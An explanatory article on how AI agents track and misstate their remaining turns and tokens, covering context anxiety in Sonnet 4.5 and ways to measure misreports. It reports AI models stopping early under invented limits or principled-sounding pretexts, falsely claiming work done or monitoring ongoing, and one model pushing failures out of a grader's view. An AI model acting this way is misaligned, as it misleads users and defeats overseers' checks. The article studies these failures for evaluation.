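# How language models misstate the turns and tokens they have left, and how a known limit changes what agents do

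## What an interaction budget is and how a model learns it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web or changing files. Agents can work for hours without a person stepping in, and every action uses resources, so the people who run them usually set a limit. This limit, called the interaction budget, may be a number of actions, an amount of money, a length of time, or a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The unused part of the budget is the agent's allowance left.

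Agents often misstate how much of their budget is left. An agent may say it is nearly out of budget when most of it remains, or plan a long round of tests when it has only two actions left. A misreport is any statement by a model about its remaining budget that differs from the true figure, whether the model made the error itself or was given a wrong number.

The cost to finish is the number of turns or tokens the agent would still need to complete the task. It is separate from the budget the agent has left, but people easily confuse the two, and some papers add to the confusion by calling the cost to finish the "remaining budget". An agent may know exactly that it has ten actions left and have no idea that it needs fifteen to finish.

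### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, so an agent also needs a program, called the harness, to carry out the model's requests and return the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. When converted back into text, the new tokens form either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call.

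Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run of this kind with Claude, the company's family of models. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model runs the tests, sees three fail, and reads the source file and the test file. It edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. Then it writes one sentence saying the bug is fixed. Research on agents usually calls an action and the observation that follows it a turn, or a step, so this run took three turns and a closing message.

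The model retains nothing between queries. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, and Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the requests stateless partly for customers who do not want their data stored. So the model can take into account only the parts of its past that are in the current prompt.

The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. The window has to hold the standing instructions, the tool definitions, every message, every tool result and the model's new output. One big file can use thousands of tokens in a single turn.

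When the context window fills, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two options for Claude. The model can write the summary on Anthropic's servers, or developers can run their own summarizer. Which option they choose affects whether a countdown is accurate.

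A context window and an interaction budget are separate limits, even when both are measured in tokens. The context window limits how many tokens the model can hold at one time, and compaction frees space in it. The interaction budget limits the total an agent can use, so tokens already used can't be recovered.

### Four ways to know the allowance left

The harness counts turns and tokens, and its developer decides whether the model sees the count. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a status line shows the human how full the context window is. The model does not get this figure, according to *context-awareness*, the documentation of a third-party plugin written to supply it, and if asked, it mostly guesses from the length of the conversation. A *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum makes the same complaint about Codex, calling the agent "effectively blind to its own operating constraints"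 although the human operator has the information. These sources are weak evidence about how models behave, but the limitation they describe follows from the loop itself, since a model cannot use a figure that is not in its prompt.

That leaves four ways for a model to learn how much of its allowance is left. The simplest is for someone to state the limit at the start, say thirty turns. This adds almost no overhead, but the stated limit equals the remaining allowance only at that point. After that, the model has to subtract what it has used, which requires a correct count.

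A countdown is a figure for the remaining allowance that the harness or the model's provider puts into the input and updates as work proceeds, so the model doesn't have to do the subtraction. The plugin for Claude Code supplies one. A sample line from *context-awareness* gives 32% of the window used, an average of 0.38% per tool call, and about 179 tool calls remaining. The last number is the other 68% divided by 0.38, so it holds only if future calls use as much of the window as past ones did, and the documentation warns that a single large file can change it sharply. The "100%" mark is the point, slightly short of the full window, at which Claude Code compacts the conversation, so the agent has about 179 calls until the next summary and can go on working after that. While the window is less than a quarter full, the plugin adds its brief update only after every tenth tool call, to save tokens,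 so the latest figure in the prompt may be several actions old.

Some agents also have tools that the model can query for usage information. OpenClaw, an agent program, has a tool named `session_status` that reports usage and time for the current session, according to its *session tool* documentation. Codex has a similar tool, `get_goal`, which accompanies its `/goal` command. Simon Willison reported on his weblog that this command keeps the agent looping until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its token budget. According to the tool description quoted in an article on the Chinese developer site CSDN, `get_goal` returns token use, elapsed time and "remaining token budget". Tools like these can give the model a fresh figure, but only when it calls them, and each query uses up a tool call and some tokens.

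Without any of these, the model can only count its own transcript. Counting turns is feasible in principle, because the actions and observations appear separately in the prompt. Tokens are harder to count, because text doesn't come with token numbers attached and the same text can produce different token counts in different models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement reports that this model's new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. A document that took 100,000 tokens under the old model could take about 135,000 under the new one.

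The transcript may also be incomplete. Claude models can write out their reasoning, or "thinking", before they act or answer. By default, Anthropic's servers remove old thinking from the conversation once the cycle of tool calls it belonged to ends. This applies to Sonnet and Haiku models up to version 4.5 and Opus models before 4.5. The customer has paid for those tokens, but the model can no longer see them, so if it counts only what remains, its total will be too low. Compaction has the same effect on a larger scale, since it may reduce fifty turns to a one-page summary that may not state how many turns there were.

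### Two countdowns from Anthropic

Anthropic's documentation describes two countdowns that measure different things. For the older one, which the company calls context awareness, its servers add two tags to the input. The first is in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request, and contains the number 200000. The second appears after each tool call, for example "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Developers don't turn this on or send the tags themselves.

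Anthropic's current document says that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive these tags, though a November 2025 document also listed three other models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date of Sonnet 4.5 on the company's own platforms, which leaves Haiku 4.5 as the only model there that still gets the tags. The 165,000 in the example is the number of tokens left in the context window. On these two models, that number may not match the total tokens used, because the servers remove the models' old thinking. Context anxiety is a model's habit of wrapping up work early because it wrongly judges its context window to be nearly full.

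The newer countdown is the task budget, which Anthropic launched in public beta with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and has extended to most of its later models. A developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the total covers the model's thinking, its tool calls, the results of those calls and its written output. The servers insert a marker with the number of tokens remaining and update it as the model works.

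In the documentation's example, a model has a budget of 100,000 tokens to audit a code repository for security problems. The run takes three requests to the server. In the first, the model uses 5,000 tokens to think and ask for a list of the project's dependencies. In the second, the developer's program sends back the 2,800-token result, and the model uses another 4,000 tokens to think and ask for a search of the code. In the third, the program sends back 1,200 tokens of search results, and the model writes a 6,000-token report.

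| Request | Tokens sent to the server | Tokens charged to the budget | Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 2,800 + 4,000 = 6,800 | about 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 1,200 + 6,000 = 7,200 | about 81,000 |

The second column grows because the program resends the whole history with each request. Most of the 13,000 tokens in the third request are old: the user's message, the model's first two outputs and the first tool result. Only new tokens count against the budget, meaning those the model has just generated or is receiving for the first time. A developer who added up the input and output of every request would get about 35,800 tokens used and 64,200 left, compared with the 81,000 left in the model's budget.

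Charging for resent history would make the budget useless on long tasks. Suppose that each request adds *c* new tokens. After *n* requests the agent has done *nc* tokens' worth of work, but the conversation has passed through the server in ever longer versions, and the sum of those versions is *c*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *cn*(*n* + 1)/2. With 5,000 new tokens per request and fifty requests, the work comes to 250,000 tokens and the traffic to more than six million. The resending is a consequence of the model's lack of memory and has little to do with how much work the agent has done. (It does have to do with money. Resent history still appears on the bill as input, though caching makes it cheaper, so an allowance in dollars runs down on a different schedule from one in tokens.)

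As long as nothing has compacted the conversation, the remaining budget is the starting figure minus the conversation's current length, with each part counted once. In the example, that is 100,000 minus 19,000, or 81,000. The server can calculate this without storing earlier requests because every request includes the history. The countdown can therefore be only as accurate as that history.

### Why a displayed number can mislead

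Even with correct arithmetic, the number of turns in a run depends on how "turn" is defined. The definitions in use give three different counts for the run that fixed the failing tests.

| Definition | What makes one turn | Turns in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Usual research sense | An action and the observation that follows | 3 |
| Anthropic, on the agent loop | One cycle of the loop, with the closing reply as a turn of its own | 4 |
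| The `max_turns` setting in the same software | A cycle that uses tools | 3 |
| Bolin, on Codex | Everything from the user's message to the final reply | 1 |
| Anthropic, on task budgets | Everything the model does in response to one user message | 1 |

Under the last two definitions, a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Usage also varies within one company. The audit example in Anthropic's *Task budgets* has the same numbers in both editions, but the June 2026 edition labels its three requests "Turn 1", "Turn 2" and "Turn 3", while the current edition counts them as one turn. The description of the agent loop defines a turn as one cycle, but its passage about queued messages uses the word for a whole run that ends when it reaches its maximum number of turns. Somebody who tells a model that it has five turns left may mean five commands or five complete assignments. In what follows,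 a turn is one action and one observation unless a source counts differently.

A new user message is supposed to start a fresh task budget, but Anthropic notes that the countdown currently still includes the history of earlier assignments for as long as that history stays in the context. If the user replies to the finished audit with a second request and another budget of 100,000, the countdown should therefore begin near 81,000. The documentation also describes a more severe case, which it calls common, where the model has stopped because its budget ran out and the user writes "Continue." The developer believes the model has a full new budget, but the countdown in the model's input starts with the earlier usage already subtracted.

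Compaction can also make the countdown too high. If Anthropic's servers write the summary in the middle of a task, the tokens the agent used before it still count, although they are no longer in the conversation. If the developer's own program writes the summary, it removes the old messages from the history, which were the server's only record of those tokens. The countdown then restarts from the full total, minus the length of the summary. To prevent this, the developer has to pass the number of tokens left in a field named `remaining`. In the documentation's example, an agent with 128,000 tokens has used 45,000 before the summary, so the right value is 83,000. Without the field, the model's countdown would be 45,000 tokens too high.

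A careful developer might also misuse `remaining` by lowering it after every request while still sending the complete history. The server would then subtract the same tokens twice. After the first request of the audit, the developer would set the field to 95,000, the server would subtract the 5,000 tokens in the history, and the model would get 90,000. Anthropic's June edition warns against this because the model then wraps up earlier than its budget requires. The mistake is hard to notice because, according to the same edition, only the model receives the countdown, and the server's responses to the developer don't include it. This is the reverse of Claude Code, where the human can see the number but the model cannot. Anyone who wants to check what a model said about its task budget has to reconstruct the true amount from the token counts of each request.

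Even a correct countdown does not show when the work will stop. Anthropic describes the task budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more damage than finishing it. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, puts a hard limit on the output of a single request. The documentation's sample code sets it to 128,000 tokens and the task budget to 64,000, so one request could produce twice the budget for the entire task before being cut off. Anthropic's agent software also has hard limits on turns and dollars. When a run reaches one of them, the harness ends it and returns an error without a final answer.

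## Recorded cases of models stating the wrong amount left

An agent can misstate how many turns or tokens it has left because it is wrong about the limit or about how much it has used. For example, an agent that has used twelve of its thirty turns has eighteen left. It could report thirteen if it thought the limit was twenty-five, or twenty if it thought it had used only ten turns.

| Kind of misreport | What goes wrong | What the agent might write |
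|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | It takes the limit to be 20 turns | "I have 8 turns left." |
| Wrong tally | It counts 20 used turns instead of 12 | "I have 10 turns left." |
| Confused units | It takes a figure for one resource as a figure for another | "I have 18 minutes left." |
| Invented limit | It assumes a limit that nobody set | "We are out of time." |
| Excuse | It blames unfinished work on a shortage that does not exist | "With so few turns left, I'll leave the last tests to you." |

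An excuse can also fall into any of the other categories, because "excuse" describes the statement's purpose rather than the source of the number. If an agent really has one turn left and gives that as the reason for a missing test, it is not misreporting anything. Real cases are harder to sort than these invented ones because the people who describe them usually leave out the limit, the tally or both.

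### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and context anxiety

The best-documented case comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which makes Devin, an agent that writes software. As a conversation approached the limit of the context window, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix so that it could finish the task. Cognition's engineers had not seen this behavior in earlier models.

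That would be sensible if space were short, but the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room, because it wrongly estimated that it was near the end. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and the engineers added that it was "very precise about these wrong estimates". They gave no examples and did not report how far off the estimates were or how many sessions they had examined.

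The habit affected how Sonnet 4.5 used its tokens. The model wrote notes to itself in files, more often near the end of the window, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. It ran many tool calls in parallel early on and grew more cautious later. Parallel calls fill the window faster, so they contributed to the later caution. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin's performance fell when Cognition relied on them in place of its own summarizing system.

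Cognition first tried to correct the habit with forceful instructions. Placing them at the start of the conversation was not enough, so the engineers repeated them at the end of the prompt. They then switched to a test version of the model that Anthropic offered with a context window of one million tokens, but still limited Devin to 200,000. The model worked normally again.

To see why this matters, take two runs that have both reached 150,000 tokens. The figures are illustrative.

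| | Standard window | Million-token window, same cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the conversation | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens Devin may still use | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens left in the model's window | 50,000 | 850,000 |

The two setups in the table differ only in the last row. The model probably hurried in one of them because of the limit it believed it had. Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Context rot can't explain the difference, because it depends on the length of the text, which is the same in both setups.

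The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's page on context windows shows the countdown tag with a total of 1,000,000 tokens for models with the larger window. The trick therefore probably worked because switching on the test version changed the total in Sonnet 4.5's input from 200,000 to 1,000,000, although neither company states this.

The trick is strong evidence but not a controlled experiment. Cognition published no counts of unfinished tasks with and without it, and the test version may have differed in other ways. The trick also doesn't show whether the model was wrong about its limit or about how many tokens it had used, because a larger limit could stop the model from hurrying in either case. Suppose the model had used 100,000 tokens but thought it had used 150,000. With a limit of 200,000, it would believe it had 50,000 left, half the true figure. With a limit of a million, it would believe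 it had 850,000 left and have no reason to hurry.

Cognition's fix itself misstated the limit. Devin could use only 200,000 tokens, so any figure based on the million-token window was 800,000 too high. This worked because Cognition had its own software to summarize the conversation. A harness that simply stopped at 200,000 tokens would have cut the model off mid-task without warning.

Other accounts of the finding can make the evidence seem broader than it is. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, repeated Cognition's observations in Fortune a week later. Nolan also predicted that the habit could cut short work such as legal review or financial modeling, but the article contains no new observations.

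Anthropic independently noticed the habit and warned in its 2025 guidance for developers that Claude may try to wrap up its work as it approaches the context limit. It also supplied a sample prompt for harnesses that compact the conversation automatically, telling the model that it can continue indefinitely and should "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

A model that stops work when automatic compaction is about to free up space is treating a full window as a used-up budget. Of the errors in these accounts, this is the closest to a confusion of units, although both quantities are in tokens. Anthropic's wording may encourage the mistake. The tag that gives the model its window size is named `budget:token_budget`, and the sample prompt also calls the window a "token budget".

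### Resets and the change to Opus 4.5

In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes the same problem in a harness it built for Claude to write whole applications over several hours. It reports that models lose coherence as the context window fills, and that some also wrap up early because they believe the limit is close. Compaction alone did not get good long runs out of Sonnet 4.5, so the harness needed context resets. A reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file containing the state of the work and the next steps.

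Resets make the harness slower and more complicated, use extra tokens, and leave the new agent without any information the old one didn't write down. Compaction keeps more continuity, but Anthropic says it was not enough because the agent doesn't get a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist.

That explanation is incomplete. If a low number of remaining tokens makes the model hurry, compaction should help, since it shortens the conversation and raises the number. One possible reason it does not is that a harness normally compacts only when the window is nearly full, so the agent repeatedly reaches the point where it hurries. The earlier Anthropic harness had its agent build one feature at a time and reset the context between sessions, which may have kept it from reaching that point. The summary could also carry over the agent's earlier remarks about running out of space. Anthropic does not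 report testing either idea.

The company then moved the harness to Claude Opus 4.5. According to the same post, this model "largely removed that behavior on its own", and the engineer dropped the resets. A planner, a builder and a tester now worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction. A one-sentence prompt for a program to make retro video games led to a plan for sixteen features and a run that cost over twenty times as much as a single agent's attempt, so the job was large enough for context anxiety to have had a chance to appear.

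Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same change in stronger terms, reporting that the behavior "was gone" in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post reports how many runs stopped early under each model. "Largely" is the safer reading, particularly because a later Claude model shows some of the same behavior.

### Why exact counts did not prevent the error

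This mistake is puzzling in Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic's servers send the model a count of its remaining tokens after every tool call. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation claims that the company trained its models to use this count and to persist "until the very end rather than guessing how many tokens remain". The model that Cognition's engineers observed apparently had this count and still misstated how many tokens it had left.

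An out-of-date count would not normally explain the underestimates Cognition saw. The model receives updates only after tool calls, so the latest figure may be out of date by the time the model uses it. But if a count of 120,000 tokens left is a few thousand tokens old, the true figure is lower, and the model will overestimate what it has left. An old count is too low only if something has removed text in the meantime, such as compaction or the servers' deletion of old thinking. Even then, the next tool call would bring a new count, so the error should be brief.

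The model may instead have made up a number without checking the count. Language models produce precise false figures about many things besides their budgets, so a precise figure doesn't show that the model looked it up. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which is the technical report its developer published about the model. In one session it describes, Mythos 5 investigated a faulty software release and reported between 37,000 and 54,000 affected requests, when the real number was about one million.

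Some of the shortcuts may instead have come from overestimating the tokens needed to finish. An agent that correctly counts 50,000 remaining tokens but estimates that it needs 80,000 will also hurry. Cognition describes low estimates of the tokens left, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the published account doesn't give enough detail to separate the two causes.

Opus 4.5 is not on Anthropic's current list of models that receive the tags. If that was also true when the engineers switched their harness to Opus 4.5, the switch both gave them a differently trained model and removed the countdown from the model's input. Better training could have removed the habit, or the model could still have had the habit but no countdown to trigger it.

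Opus 4.5 and the standard Sonnet 4.5 both have 200,000-token context windows, so window size doesn't explain their different behavior. By default, the servers remove old thinking for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5. Nobody at Anthropic has linked this to context anxiety, but it means the models differ in more than their training and the tags.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a model from June 2026, provides the best evidence for the missing-tags explanation. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its work. According to the guide, the most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing such counts where they can or, if they must, to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

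Fable 5, a much later model, still shows a trace of the habit when its input includes a countdown, and Opus 4.5 might have done the same with one. But Anthropic describes the Fable 5 cases as rare, whereas the company had to redesign its harness around Sonnet 4.5. Training probably weakened the habit, and removing the countdown probably eliminated much of what was left, but these reports can't establish how much each contributed.

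Researchers could test this by running both models on the same tasks with and without the tags. It would suggest that training matters if Opus 4.5 kept working normally with a countdown, and that the tags matter if Sonnet 4.5 stopped hurrying without one. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, but Sonnet 4.6 could be tested instead. The June 2026 documentation lists Sonnet 4.6 among the models that receive tags, and the current edition does not. If Anthropic did stop sending them, developers with old logs could check whether the model now stops early less often.

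These changing lists also weaken the puzzle. Both the June edition and the current one omit Opus 4.5, but neither proves what that model received when Anthropic's engineers first tried it in their harness.

Anthropic's reassurance has the same weakness as Cognition's trick. The sentence is fixed, so if a harness adds it to every request, the model will still read that it has ample context when it has almost none. The reassurance may be worthwhile for a model that stops too soon because it wrongly believes it is running out, but that model may later wrongly believe it has plenty left.

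### Invented time limits, and the absence of turns

Some reports describe models that cite a limit nobody gave them. In *How to get Codex-5.1-Max to finish long tasks?*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes asking it to fix every problem that two code checkers had found, more than twenty in total. The agent left the work incomplete and wrote, "I wasn't able to finish this in the time we have." The user, who still had calls left on a paid plan, told it there was no time limit. After more prompting, the agent eventually completed the task.

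If the user was right, the agent invented the limit and used it as an excuse. But the post doesn't include the full transcript, and users don't always know what limits a harness has. The agent was able to continue, but this shows only that no limit had ended the task for good.

*Codex Review*, a second forum post, compares two ways of asking OpenAI's agent to look for mistakes in code. The version inside a code editor mostly found nothing, and the poster recalled that its last reasoning step mentioned "time constraints". The command-line version performed far better. The poster guessed that the editor extension had a limit of about five minutes. If so, the agent's mention of time constraints was accurate. The only evidence is this guess and a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell whether the agent misreported a limit.

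Models also estimate elapsed time badly when they aren't trying to explain anything, so it is plausible that a claim to have run out of time is an honest mistake. It could also be imitation, since people often write that they ran out of time, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the phrase as a normal way to end an incomplete report. In that case, the phrase need not reflect any belief about time.

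All of these cases concern tokens or time, and none involves a model giving a wrong number of turns or tool calls. The token cases are better supported because two companies changed their products in response, but the public evidence for them is engineers' descriptions without measurements. The evidence for each time case is one user's recollection. Sonnet 4.5's error with tokens doesn't show how well it, or any other model, would count turns.

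### When a misreport would be a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to mislead. To check a model's statement about its remaining budget, an investigator would first get the true figure from the harness. That figure can show that the statement was wrong, but not whether the model was being dishonest.

The investigator would then have to show that the model had internally represented the true figure when it made the statement. The number's presence in the prompt isn't enough, because models can fail to use information in their prompts. Better evidence would be written reasoning in which the model calculates that it has 100,000 tokens left, followed by a message telling the user it has almost none. The investigator could also stop the run at the same point and ask the model for the figure when nothing depends on the answer. If the model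 writes no reasoning, interpretability methods, which try to read information from a model's internal activity, might help.

Finally, the false figure would have to serve a purpose. An honest miscount should appear whether or not the model has unfinished work to explain. If the model gives the right figure when it has finished its work and a low one when it has skipped something, the claimed shortage looks like a pretext.

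Nothing in Cognition's account meets these conditions, and the behavior it describes suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was mistaken about how much room it had left. The model acted on its low estimates by writing notes for its own later use and changing how it ran its tools, which would be pointless if it knew it had plenty of room and only wanted an excuse to stop. The million-token trick is less decisive on this point, because the model might keep working with a larger window whether that corrected a false belief or removed an excuse.

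The published case closest to a lie is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that one pattern had been prominent in those discussions, "the model stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation", and that there was reported interpretability evidence "suggesting awareness of the shortcut". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

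If that evidence holds up, Opus 4.8 sometimes registered that it was cutting its work short and gave the user a more respectable reason. That would be strong evidence of dishonesty, but it would count as misreporting a budget only if the reason given was a shortage of tokens, turns or time, and the card does not state that it was. Reports from people who tried the model before release are no more specific. They mention early stopping, unnecessary questions and, "in a strange recurring issue", advice to the user to go to bed.

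The same card describes one instance in which Opus 4.8 exploited a limit to get its work accepted. The harness used a second model to stop the agent from ending too early, and this grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It opened the script behind the rejections, stopped writing words such as "failed", and set out to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. The agent understood the grader's limit correctly and made no false statement about its own budget. Still, this single case shows that a recent model can reason correctly about a limit and use it to mislead a checker, so a deliberate budget misreport isn't far-fetched.

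Much of what looks like lying may be a guess that the model states as fact. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026) retells a three-day session from the Opus 4.8 card in which the model was supposed to watch a series of automated tests. It kept telling the user that it was "babysitting" them, although the monitoring process had long since ended. When the user asked directly, the model admitted that this was false and explained what had happened. It could find the truth when asked, but it may not have checked before writing the earlier updates.

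*Mythos 5 Failure Log* reports that stating unverified guesses as fact was the most common failure in the 886 sessions Anthropic examined for Mythos 5, with 41 occurrences. Claiming unfinished or unchecked work as done came next, with 16. None of the article's six patterns is specifically a false statement about a budget. However, a model that stated how many tokens it had left without looking it up would fit the first pattern, so such cases could have been counted there without being labeled as budget errors.

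False claims about completed work should be kept separate from misreports of the turns or tokens left. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relates an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code eighty files to check, and it reported checking all eighty after opening eleven. The account is third-hand. In this account, the agent did not claim to be short of turns or tokens, so its false number was about the work done, not the budget left. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished, which is an improvement on a related problem but doesn't show whether the model states its remaining budget correctly.

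Early stopping alone doesn't reveal what a model believes about its remaining tokens, because an instruction to be brief can also make an agent do less. Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, who concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic attributed the change to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

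A token shortage might also change a model's work without the model mentioning it. The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a test of 250 requests in which token limits led Claude to degrade its work 20 to 44 percent of the time, with no warning in its text. This is weak evidence from one blogger, who designed the experiment with Claude Code. The post also reports second-hand that Anthropic has found internal "desperation" signals when Claude runs low on tokens. If such signals track how many tokens the model believes it has left, they could help distinguish a sincere mistake from a pretext.

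Anthropic's standard tests are not designed to catch any of this. The automated audit of Opus 4.8 put each model through about 2,600 investigations and scored it on several dozen dimensions. The dishonesty scores cover invented file contents, important omissions and failure to disclose lazy behavior, among other things, but no separate score covers false statements about a budget. In a passage that *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that its more targeted tests of diligence are short "toy" evaluations, which predict less about the long sessions where these failures are most likely.

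## Measuring misreports and tracing their causes

No published benchmark appears to score the accuracy of models' reports of how many turns they have left. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed earlier tests of agents and found none that scored models' reports to the harness on whether work remains. The paper's own benchmark scores the reported stage of a task, such as "ready to act" or "completed". A number of turns is easier to check than a stage, because a researcher can ask the model once and compare its answer with the harness log.

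### The signed error

Suppose a harness stops an agent after *N* turns. Once the agent has completed *k* of them, it has *N* − *k* left, and the log shows this. If the agent states that it has *s* turns left, the signed error is

*e* = *s* − (*N* − *k*).

A negative error means the agent has more turns left than it estimates, so it may stop early. Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many tokens it had left. If the error is positive, the harness may cut the agent off in the middle of its work.

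The table is an invented illustration, with a limit of 30 turns and five questions.

| Turns completed | Turns truly left | Turns stated | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| 18 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| 24 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The errors add up to −5, so the mean signed error, or bias, is −1. On average, this agent reports one turn fewer than it has. The absolute errors add up to 9, so the mean absolute error is 1.8. One answer in five is exactly right.

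An investigator needs all three figures because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias. If the agent had answered 13 instead of 8 after turn 18, the bias would be zero, although four of the five answers would still be wrong. The individual errors also matter, because even a small one can end a run early. The last error is only −2, but the agent reported that it had no turns left and would stop with two unused.

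The word "left" can produce errors by itself. An agent in the middle of turn 12 of 30 has 18 turns left if the current turn doesn't count and 19 if it does. An agent that counts correctly but uses a different convention from the investigator's will be off by one every time and score 0% on exact answers. Some harnesses also count a closing reply as a turn, so the agent may subtract one for the answer it is about to give. The investigator should therefore specify in the question whether the current turn counts and that answering does not use up a turn. If a constant error of one disappears when the investigator rewords the question, the agent had misunderstood the wording.

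Missing and unreadable answers need to be counted separately from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues told agents to end every message to a customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. Of the eleven deployed models that they ran on the full set of telecom tasks, four included the tag no more than about a tenth of the times it was due. GPT-6 Astra put its tags inside a wrapper that the scoring program rejected, so it scored zero at every stage. When the researchers removed the wrapper, the same answers were 100% correct in the middle of tasks and 48.1% correct at the end. If they had counted unreadable answers as wrong, they would have concluded that the model could not identify the stage of a task at all.

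### Asking without disturbing the run

Asking an agent about its budget may remind it that it has one, and its answer stays in the prompt afterwards. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that reporting can reduce task completion. In one comparison, agents that had to report their status completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runs ended when they made no more tool calls. But the two groups also had different stopping rules, and 22.7% of the reporting runs ended because the agent left out its marker, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question.

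It is cleaner to replay part of a recorded run, ask the question at the end, and discard the answer. Other kinds of testing already do something similar. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks how models change their judgments as evidence arrives, asks its question without changing the conversation. *TokenCast* (2026) uses a separate session to estimate an agent's token use and leaves that session's tokens out of the total.

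Keeping old answers out of the prompt matters because one wrong number can lead to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running sum. The researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier sums was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Even very large models showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

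Errors also tend to cluster within runs. Wang and colleagues found that, in the three deployments whose accuracy fell most as tasks went on, every mid-task report was wrong in 44 to 67% of the runs that had at least two. A hundred answers from five runs are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred from separate runs.

### Varying what the agent can see

To find out why an agent is wrong about how many turns it has left, an investigator can vary what the agent is told about the limit. If the limit is undisclosed, the correct answer is that the number of turns left can't be determined. Runs with secret limits of 20 and 60 turns look identical up to turn 20, so any number the agent gives by then is a guess, perhaps based on limits in its training data. Stating the limit once tests whether the agent can count its turns, which a countdown every turn doesn't test because the agent only has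 to copy the latest figure.

The harness can also state a false limit, such as 20 turns when it will enforce 30. An agent that relies on this limit and counts correctly will have an error of −10 at every turn up to the twentieth, while one that ignores it will give the same answers as before. The investigator should score these answers against both limits, since an agent can reason correctly from the false one.

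Each of these four conditions can run with a complete history or a compacted one. Suppose the harness states a limit of 30 turns once, replaces the first 20 turns with a summary, and lets the agent take five more. The agent has five turns left. If it counts only the turns it can see, it will state 25, an error of +20. Adding "20 turns completed" to the summary should fix the error. If it doesn't, the agent is failing to use information it has.

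| Cause | Pattern in the errors | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed counting | Errors start small and grow as the run goes on | A countdown removes them |
| Stale number | The stated figure was right some turns ago, and the error equals the number of turns since | A fresh figure just before the question removes them |
| Guess from training | The same few round numbers keep coming up | The answers stay the same when the harness states a different limit |
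| Misunderstood unit | Errors grow with the number of tool calls per turn | Defining "turn" in the question removes them |
| Wrong limit | The error is the same at every turn | The agent gives the wrong limit when asked for it |

Several causes can operate at once, so the investigator should also ask for the limit and the number of turns used, each in its own replay. The error then splits into parts:

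error in turns left = error in the limit − error in turns used + subtraction error.

Suppose an agent has used 12 of its 30 turns, leaving 18, but reports a limit of 30, 10 turns used and 21 left. Its total error is +3. It has the limit right, so +2 comes from undercounting the turns used and +1 from a subtraction mistake, because 30 minus 10 is 20.

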